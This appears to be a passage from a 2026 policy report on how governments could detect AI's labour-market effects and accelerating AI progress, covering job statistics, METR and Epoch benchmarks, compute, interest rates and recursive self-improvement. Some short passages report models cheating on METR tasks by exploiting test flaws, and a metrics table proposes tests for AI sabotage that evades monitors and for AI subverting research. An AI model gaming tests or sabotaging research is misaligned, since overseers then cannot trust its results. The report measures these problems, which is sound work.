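Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity and equal weights on the two, a single stage of production would look like this:

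output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the AI's contribution and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Even if *A* became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but any weights give a ceiling as long as people do part of the work.

The gains shrank further once the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found that more new apps had appeared overall since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

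The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where some of the largest gains could be. The ceiling would also rise if AI took over reviewing and releasing, and models are improving at both. A 30% increase in releases is already large by the standards of most new technologies.

### Young workers

The labour evidence is more contested. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use payroll records up to June 2026 from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. They compare employment in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with employment in less exposed ones. They find no widespread job loss, but they do find an employment shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. Experienced workers in those occupations have no comparable shortfall.

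Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), reports that employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the least exposed between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed group is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the least exposed (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines are largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

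Remote work is one rival explanation, since many exposed occupations are desk jobs that people can do from home, and employers may be reluctant to take on beginners whom they can't train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for exposure to remote work and to higher interest rates, and after leaving out technology firms. That weakens the remote-work explanation but doesn't rule it out. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI spread, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe their results as patterns and don't claim that AI caused them.

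Other economists see little effect so far. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. The wider economy also makes AI's effect harder to isolate. In February, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted that American job creation had been near zero over the past year (*What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, 2026), and young people struggle to find work in a weak market regardless of AI.

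The two Stanford findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because surveys generally assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who would have become a programmer but has never had a job isn't counted as an unemployed programmer, and one who works in a café isn't counted as unemployed. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, unemployment rates by occupation may be among the last statistics to show the effect.

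### How long the statistics take

A government that waits for observable effects has to wait for statisticians as well. The delay has four parts.

- **Collection.** Surveys need people to answer them and staff to run them. The American government shutdown in autumn 2025 stopped the monthly household survey, so October 2025 has no official unemployment rate.
- **Publication.** Monthly job figures normally appear early in the following month. Quarterly estimates of economic output take about a month after the quarter ends, and detailed breakdowns take longer.
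- **Revision.** The US Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each month's job count twice, then checks its figures against tax records once a year. In September 2025 it estimated that it had overcounted jobs in March of that year by 911,000.
- **Attribution.** Economists have to work out how much of a change AI caused, as opposed to interest rates, trade or an ordinary downturn.

Attributing effects to AI takes by far the longest. The August 2026 study of young workers came out about six weeks after its data ended, which is very fast, but almost four years after ChatGPT's release. It still couldn't determine how much of the gap was due to AI. Even with a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon would double six times between ChatGPT's release and the study.

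Better data can shorten the other three delays. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now updates the main results every month. It uses beginners in exposed jobs as a leading indicator for the rest of the economy, on the theory that AI will affect them first. If that theory is right, the dashboard might give a year or more of warning, but the alarm will be false if young workers are simply suffering from a weak job market.

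### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether computing was about to push growth far above its historical rate. He reasoned that this depends on how easily information technology can replace everything else. He looked for signs of transformative AI in national accounts, where an acceleration should eventually be obvious.

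Suppose that information products improve by 10% a year and everything else by 1%. Overall growth is about 1.5% if people spend 5% of their money on information products, and 5.5% if they spend half. The share rises only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, so that people buy enough extra information products to outweigh the falling price. The ratio of information spending to other spending then grows by about (σ − 1) × 9% a year. The share takes about 130 years to go from 5% to half if σ is 1.25, and about 33 years if σ is 2.

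On the production side, if machines can easily replace workers, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, and growth in productivity and wages should speed up. Nordhaus tested these and several related predictions against American data, and most of the tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity appeared to be about a century away.

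Nordhaus's data end before ChatGPT, so his results are only weak evidence about today's AI. His tests are still useful, because they don't depend on benchmarks or on what AI companies disclose. The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found in software is also well below the threshold of 1, though it describes one industry's production process rather than the whole economy. Anyone who reran the tests today would have to interpret them carefully, because the boom in data centres would raise information technology's share of the capital stock even if the AI they run turned out to be useless. Productivity is harder to inflate in this way, but it changes late and takes years to measure well, so the tests are better at confirming a transformation than at warning of one.

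### Harm that doesn't need wide adoption

Slow adoption offers much less protection against attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to redesign a company or wait for a regulator. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026), who accepts their account of jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable new capabilities could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release.

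Kapoor and Narayanan think such restrictions would fail because rivals and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They would rather strengthen defences that work against any attacker, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find flaws in hospital software. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these programs, and defenders adopted them as standard tools.

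*AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that earlier transitions were rough, with a period when 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. Its account of diffusion suggests that the next one could be worse. A hospital or a small town's water company will adopt AI defences slowly, for the reasons the paper gives, while a criminal group can use a new model the day it gets one. If restrictions delay criminals' access to a dangerous model by four months and securing a hospital network takes 18, the work has to begin at least 14 months before the model exists.

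Kapoor and Narayanan would probably agree, since they want governments to fund defences and build early-warning systems in advance. They also admit that the American government has done little of this, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. So even the leading advocates of responding to effects don't recommend waiting to improve security. Their case for waiting is about jobs, the wider economy and restrictions on AI companies.

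### Benefits that extend themselves

For jobs, the biggest danger in waiting is sudden displacement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it implausible because companies would still have to reorganise their work. That argument is weaker for an AI system that could join a firm as a remote employee, use its existing software and pick up its unwritten rules on the job. Nobody has shown that such a system is close, but a plan for responding to job losses should include what to do if they come quickly.

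The United States already has one response that works without a forecast. Unemployed workers in most states can claim benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a 1970 federal law adds up to 13 more when unemployment in their state is high and rising. Under an optional version of the rule, which each state can adopt, the extra weeks begin once the state's unemployment rate has averaged at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 10% higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. Congress doesn't have to vote again, and the slowest part of the statistical delay is removed because nobody has to prove that AI caused the job losses.

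The programme still reacts slowly. Suppose a state starts with 4.5% unemployment, and AI then adds 0.2 percentage points a month. The rate reaches 6.5% after ten months, and the three-month average reaches it after eleven. With the time needed to publish the data and the programme's short starting delay, the extra weeks of benefits begin after about a year. Someone who lost their job in the first month would have run out of ordinary benefits six months earlier.

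Even this response works only because legislators wrote the rules, agreed how to pay for them and set up state offices long before any particular recession. When the Covid pandemic hit, the existing systems weren't good enough. In March 2020, Congress wanted to replace workers' lost wages, but many states' computers were too old to calculate a separate top-up for each person. Congress therefore gave every claimant an extra $600 a week, and many people received more than they had earned at work. Some states still took weeks or months to pay.

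Extended benefits would also miss the people who may be feeling AI's effects first. Eligibility depends on past earnings, so a graduate who can't find a first job usually gets nothing, however high unemployment rises. Helping these graduates would require a different trigger, such as their employment rate, and a different payment, perhaps a subsidy to employers who hire beginners. A government could wait for evidence before starting the payments, but it would need to pass the law and build the payment system beforehand.

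## What public measurements reveal about acceleration

Employment statistics show AI's effects late, so a government that wants earlier warning has to watch AI itself, along with the money and expectations around it. Public tests measure the best models' capabilities reasonably well but are much worse at showing whether progress has sped up. That matters because a faster trend may mean that programmes that take a long time should already have begun.

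### Level and growth rate

If the doubling time of the time horizon falls from seven months to four, the horizon after *t* months will be 2^(*t*/4 − *t*/7) times its value under the old trend.

| Months since the change | Horizon compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 times |
| 6 | 1.6 times |
| 12 | 2.4 times |
| 18 | 3.8 times |
| 24 | 5.9 times |

The first few gaps between the old and new trends are smaller than the error in a single measurement. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 22 hours, and each end is a factor of 2.5 away. One measurement that imprecise couldn't rule out the old trend until nearly 13 months after the change, even if analysts knew the old trend exactly.

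A series of models gives stronger evidence than a single model because independent errors partly cancel out. If companies release eight frontier models a year, and METR measures each one about as precisely as it measured Mythos Preview, analysts could rule out the old rate after about nine months by fitting a line to all the results. This assumes they know when the change began. In practice they have to search for a break at any date, which makes it easier to find one by chance.

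Errors that affect every model equally have little effect on the estimated growth rate. If METR's human testers were all 20% too slow, every horizon would be 20% too long and the growth rate would stay the same. Errors on long tasks are more serious because the newest models' results depend mostly on those tasks, so a mistake there can look like a change in the growth rate.

For a planner, this favours triggers based on a level, such as 28 hours, rather than the doubling time. Testers may know within weeks of a model's release roughly whether it has passed 28 hours, but they may need a year to find out that the doubling time has changed. By then, 28 hours could be the wrong trigger.

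### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as METR tests new models, describes the method in detail. As of May 2026, METR used more than a hundred tasks. For most of them, it hired professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It ran each model six times on every task, or about 1,000 runs per model.

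The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. An experienced colleague would often be faster. A model's odds of success also vary between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

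METR's biggest problem is a shortage of long tasks. When a model succeeds on almost everything in the suite, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than most of the tasks, so the estimate depends on only a few of them. This is why METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. New long tasks are expensive because skilled people have to be timed doing them. Timing three people on each of 20 month-long tasks would take about 10,000 hours, or more than five years of work for one person.

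Cheating has become another problem. A model sometimes passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it, so METR searches the runs for suspected cheating and has several people review them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest and highest figures differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. That range is far too wide to detect a change in the trend from this model.

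METR also needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, sometimes takes much longer, and skips some models altogether. In May it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In March it had corrected a statistical mistake that affected earlier results. When METR changed its task suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series, partly because some were no longer available. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but each estimate has more influence on a trend fitted to 14 models than on one fitted to 33.

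In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the full title of their update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The fast doubling times come mainly from work that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such work by rewarding correct answers automatically. Progress on research judgement could be much slower, and nobody has a comparable series of measurements for it.

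Naam goes further and argues that the best-known charts mislead about growth as well as level. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If he is right, a government that treated METR's time horizon as a measure of office work would get a false alarm. Five months of data from one company is too little to settle the question, but a similar comparison with more data could.

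### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI tests stop being useful because models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, an academic test on which GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many later models clustered in the high 80s, so their scores were of little use for comparing them.

Models have saturated more recent tests faster. FrontierMath's hardest tier contains research-level mathematics problems, and the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed FrontierMath among the tests on which models were well below expert level. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier, and Epoch, which runs the test, had declared that tier saturated.

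The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by linking many tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 3, an improvement of 0.5 then takes it to 82%. But for a model that is already 1.5 above the test's difficulty, the same improvement only raises the score from 98.9% to 99.8%. The single test hides the gain, while a harder test would show it clearly.

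Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The method can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as scores from enough other models connect their tests. It doesn't use dates or computing power, so the trend over time doesn't come from an assumption about progress. Epoch's public version rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

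The index is cheap to produce and draws on far more evidence than any one test. It also tracks METR's results closely, with a linear fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon explaining 85% of the variation between models. Under that fit, the yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found among the best models corresponds to the time horizon doubling every four to five months.

Its single score can't show that a model is strong at coding but weak at interpreting images, which is a common pattern among Anthropic's models. Tests of mathematics and reasoning probably have too much weight, and splitting a test in two would double its influence. New tests tend to look harder than they are until some models do well on them. Lewis's objection about unequal units also applies, because modelling assumptions determine the size of the units, much as they do for IQ. Test designers also work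 with current models in mind, so a steeper line could partly reflect a change in the tests. The agreement with METR's series, which is built differently, makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

### The UK's cyber series

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, keeps a similar series for hacking tasks, which it also measures by how long they would take a human expert.

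In late 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Early in 2026 it revised the doubling time to less than five months, and the strongest models of that spring, including Claude Mythos Preview, exceeded even the faster trend. Progressing from one-hour to 40-hour tasks would take about 43 months if the length doubled every eight months, and about 27 if it doubled every five. An official who had planned around the first estimate would therefore have about 16 months less to prepare than expected.

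A security ministry would find the series more useful than a general index because the series measures something close to the actual danger. The institute also tests some models before their release, so the government can learn what they can do a few weeks before the public does. But a simulated network usually has no staff trying to catch the intruder, so a model that succeeds there may not succeed against a well-defended company. As with METR's suite, a shortage of hard tasks makes the newest results the least certain.

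### How long the 2024 acceleration took to find

AI progress has sped up at least once since 2023, and the public record shows how long analysts took to notice. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend, the best fit was 8 April 2024, when the growth rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

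*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) was the earliest report of this break in the index. Its data ran to 17 November, according to Epoch AI's summary, so the break was detected about 20 months after it occurred. With a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would have grown 32-fold in that time. A planner still assuming a seven-month doubling time would have expected it to grow about sevenfold.

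That figure depends on the date of the bend, which Epoch AI's 90% interval places between March 2023 and August 2024. That range implies a delay of about 16 to 33 months. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. If they caused a sudden jump, fitting the trend with two connected lines would date the bend too early, and the true delay would be about 15 months.

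METR raised the possibility of an acceleration sooner, noting when it introduced the time horizon in March 2025 that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four during 2024. That was 11 months after Epoch's April 2024 date for the acceleration, but Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change in METR's own series to October 2024, only five months before METR's paper. The evidence at that stage came from a handful of models, so a finance ministry would have had good reason to want more.

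The index's error margins suggest that detecting the acceleration with it would have taken about a year at best. The growth rates before and after the acceleration differ by 7.1 points a year. When o1-preview appeared in September 2024, the new trend would have been about three points above the old one, and the model's interval was ten points wide. By the release of o3 in April 2025, the gap had grown to about seven points and the interval had narrowed to five.

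Ho and colleagues are more optimistic about future detection. They simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress and found that their method usually detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. If the chance of a real acceleration in a given period were one in five and the method never missed one, only about 40% of its detections would be correct.

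Their alarm would also have missed the 2024 acceleration. It was set to go off when the growth rate at least doubled, and in the real data the rate rose by a factor of 1.95. Epoch later estimated the factor at about 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. A lower threshold would have caught the change but produced even more false alarms. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation, which makes it much better suited to triggering a review than to triggering spending.

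Confirmation took longer still, until April 2026, when Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight possible growth curves on four measures, judging each curve by how well it predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. A separate, faster trend for reasoning models did best, but several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine the rate precisely. The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers probably hadn't trained models for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data for it, which may have been too little to show a change in trend.

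### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

For most of the year, outsiders had trouble telling whether AI progress was accelerating. In September, Epoch AI described the frontier of its index as a straight line since September 2024, rising 14 points a year. That series showed no sign of a second acceleration.

By contrast, METR published an estimate on 5 November of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, as Globaia notes, and that version could include models Anthropic hadn't released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest of those models, was 1.7.

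In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate hadn't changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Including the internal models made that argument much harder to defend. The delay this time was about 13 months, even though METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, and it would have been longer if Anthropic hadn't invited them.

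The finding could be wrong, or too narrow to matter much. Infobae reports that METR warned the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. METR's wider range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times.

More data may not settle disagreements about how automating AI research will affect progress. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers from AI companies, government and universities discussed the subject. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off early. The two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each can explain the same new result in its own way. Toner and colleagues conclude that outsiders may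 be unable to detect an extreme acceleration in advance, or to rule one out.

### Computing power and revenue

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It can give earlier warning than test scores because companies have to spend capital on ordering chips and building data centres well before they train a model. Sarma and colleagues rate it among the most robust signals. They caution that a company needs enough compute to build a much better model, but having the compute doesn't guarantee one.

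According to the data behind Epoch AI's analysis, xAI used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, while OpenAI used roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, less than a seventh as many. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher on both the index and the time horizon.

These compute figures are outside estimates, because the companies seldom publish their own. Epoch's range for GPT-5 spans a factor of ten. If compute for the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, that range equals about 18 months of growth, so a modest change in the trend could easily go unnoticed.

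Measuring compute also leaves out improvements in software. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, although their estimates range from almost no change to a 50-fold reduction across different groups of models. On the central estimate, better software accounts for slightly more than half of yearly progress. If AI speeds up AI research, much of the effect should appear in software. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so someone tracking only chips and data centres would have missed it.

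Revenue is a better measure of whether customers find AI useful. According to OpenAI's finance chief, the company's annualised revenue was about $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. It roughly tripled each year, so it showed little sign of the acceleration that Epoch dates to 2024. Revenue can also rise because a company hires more salespeople or offers heavy discounts, and it doesn't reflect capabilities the company keeps for itself. Stock market listings, such as Anthropic's recent one, should at least make the figures more regular and reliable.

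### Real interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. People who expect AI to kill them have less reason to save too. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return. A simplified version of the relationship is

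*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's general impatience, *δ* is the yearly probability of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, no extinction risk and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people come to expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add another five points.

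Rates were far below that level in 2023, and Chow and his colleagues took this as evidence that investors didn't expect transformative AI within the next few decades. Rates are an attractive indicator because they update every trading day and investors lose money if they are wrong.

The evidence since then has been hard to interpret. Real yields on long-term American government bonds rose from below zero in 2021 to more than 2% in 2025, but tighter central bank policy and heavy government borrowing could explain the rise without AI. In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this would mean investors had lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely.

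Low real interest rates have other possible explanations. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down even if the economy is about to boom. An investor who is sure that rates will rise in ten years may also be unable to keep betting on it for that long. A large, unexplained rise in long-term real rates would deserve a finance ministry's attention. But low rates are weak reassurance, because they mostly show that investors don't expect a transformation, and investors have no inside knowledge of most AI laboratories.

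### How well forecasters have done

Nobody can check forecasts of transformative AI yet, but many predictions about AI performance on tests can now be compared with results. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

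A more recent forecast missed by just as much. *Think Fast*, a study of how long a task AI can do without writing out its reasoning, used data up to April 2026 and predicted that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same authors, put the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate couldn't be more precise because Astra had nearly saturated the tasks.

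Predicted slowdowns have also not appeared so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reported that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when companies would no longer be able to expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) so quickly. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is still about tenfold a year, though the prediction could still come true in 2027.

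Errors in AI forecasts don't all go in the same direction, so planners can't correct them by shifting every forecast earlier. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores, but Naam's data suggest that people who extrapolate from those scores overestimate what AI can do at work. Sarma and colleagues add that people who forecast well on short, precise questions may not do so on vague ones, such as when AI will reach human level. They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, in which the dates experts predicted looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

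### Comparing the indicators

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent the evidence is. The ratings don't measure how well it predicts a date. They rate compute trends, capital investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as high, the observed link between a model's scale and its performance as medium, and specific dates and forecasts of economic impact as low. They don't rate the capability series, and they treat tests as a separate problem because of saturation and gaming.

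These ratings help a planner decide whether to take early arrival seriously. They are less useful for detecting an acceleration, because the robust signals also respond to many other things. A sensible monitoring team would use a capability series as an early warning, then check it against evidence with different weaknesses. For example, if the time horizon and the UK's cyber series both steepen, the team could look for the same change in real work before advising ministers to spend heavily.

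| Indicator | What it leads | Update interval | Main source of false alarms | Main source of missed warnings | RAND rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Automation of software work and AI research | Irregular, from days to months | Gains that don't carry over to work a computer can't score | Too few long tasks, and unreleased models | Not rated |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Wider use of AI in technical work | After major releases, once enough test scores exist | Random variation, and training aimed at the tests | Saturated tests, and unreleased models | Not rated |
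| UK cyber series | AI-run cyberattacks | Every few months | Simulated targets with no active defenders | Too few hard tasks | Not rated |
| Training compute | More capable models, by months | Irregular outside estimates | Large training runs that achieve little | Better software | High |
| Company revenue | Broader economic effects | Quarterly for listed companies, irregular for others | Discounts and sales campaigns | Capabilities that companies keep for themselves | Not rated |
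| Real interest rates | Economic growth, if investors are right | Every trading day | Government borrowing and central bank policy | Investors who don't expect transformative AI | Not rated |
| Forecasts of arrival dates | Transformative AI itself | Continuous online, yearly or less often for large surveys | Changed definitions, and forecasters who copy each other | A habit of underestimating progress on tests | High for the direction of change, low for specific dates |

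## What AI companies can measure about their own research

Analysts needed well over a year of public test results to find the acceleration of 2024. AI companies could see the next one much sooner, because it may begin in their own research. As AI takes on more of the work of developing AI, better models arrive faster and can then take on more of that work. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at leading companies often use a new model before its public release, when outsiders can't yet test it. One employee had used internal AI tools to build about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone.

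If automated research becomes a large commercial advantage, companies may keep their best models to themselves for longer, and public tests will fall further behind. The earliest sign of faster progress could therefore be a change in how companies do research. How useful that sign would be to a planner depends on how strongly advances in AI speed up further AI research.

### When the feedback sustains itself

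*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

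In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and research produces better algorithms. Progress sustains itself if

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points has to roughly double research productivity, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself only if adopting Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

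The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that estimate, but even a fourfold gain would be only 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

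The gap between those two percentages could be smaller. If research inputs still tripled, Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms become six times as efficient each year would lower the threshold to about 9%, and a tenfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, would lower it to 7%. But if Claude had only doubled productivity, the gain per point would be about 4%, well below all three thresholds. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

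An acceleration could also stall. AI might speed up only some parts of model development, and some of those have little room to improve. A program that already uses chips at 50% of their potential, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Research might also run short of data or of computing power for experiments. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at most other work.

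The start of a self-sustaining acceleration might be hard to see. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, much like that of an infectious disease. The number is the boost that better AI gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If it is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, a small extra improvement grows by at most 20% per cycle and takes almost two years to double, so at first nobody could tell it from ordinary progress. A company can also progress very quickly with a number below one by buying more chips.

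Burtsev uses a mathematical model to show that the industry as a whole can pass the threshold even when no single company does. Suppose each of two similar companies has a number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, for a combined 1.1. Each company could then truthfully report that its own feedback was too weak to sustain itself. Nobody has yet measured the number for a real company.

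### Fourteen metrics

AI companies hold most of the data needed to estimate the feedback. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could track. The table groups them by what they measure and gives the paper's ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
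|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Capability | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Capability | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Actual use | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Actual use | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
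| Actual use | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Actual use | Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Oversight | Tests of whether monitors catch deliberate sabotage by AI | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Oversight | Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
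| Oversight | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Resources | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Resources | How the company divides its computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| Resources | Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate |

The capability tests are leading indicators, because a model has to be able to do a task before a company can hand the task over to it. Many of the other metrics lag, since they record automation that has already happened. They are still useful because a high test score doesn't show that anyone has changed how they work.

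The oversight metrics cover a different danger, that AI does more of the research than people can check. If a company reviews AI's work as much as before but finds more defects, it needs more oversight. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if defects rose while AI was taking a larger part in major decisions, such as whether to start a big training run.

### How the measures could mislead

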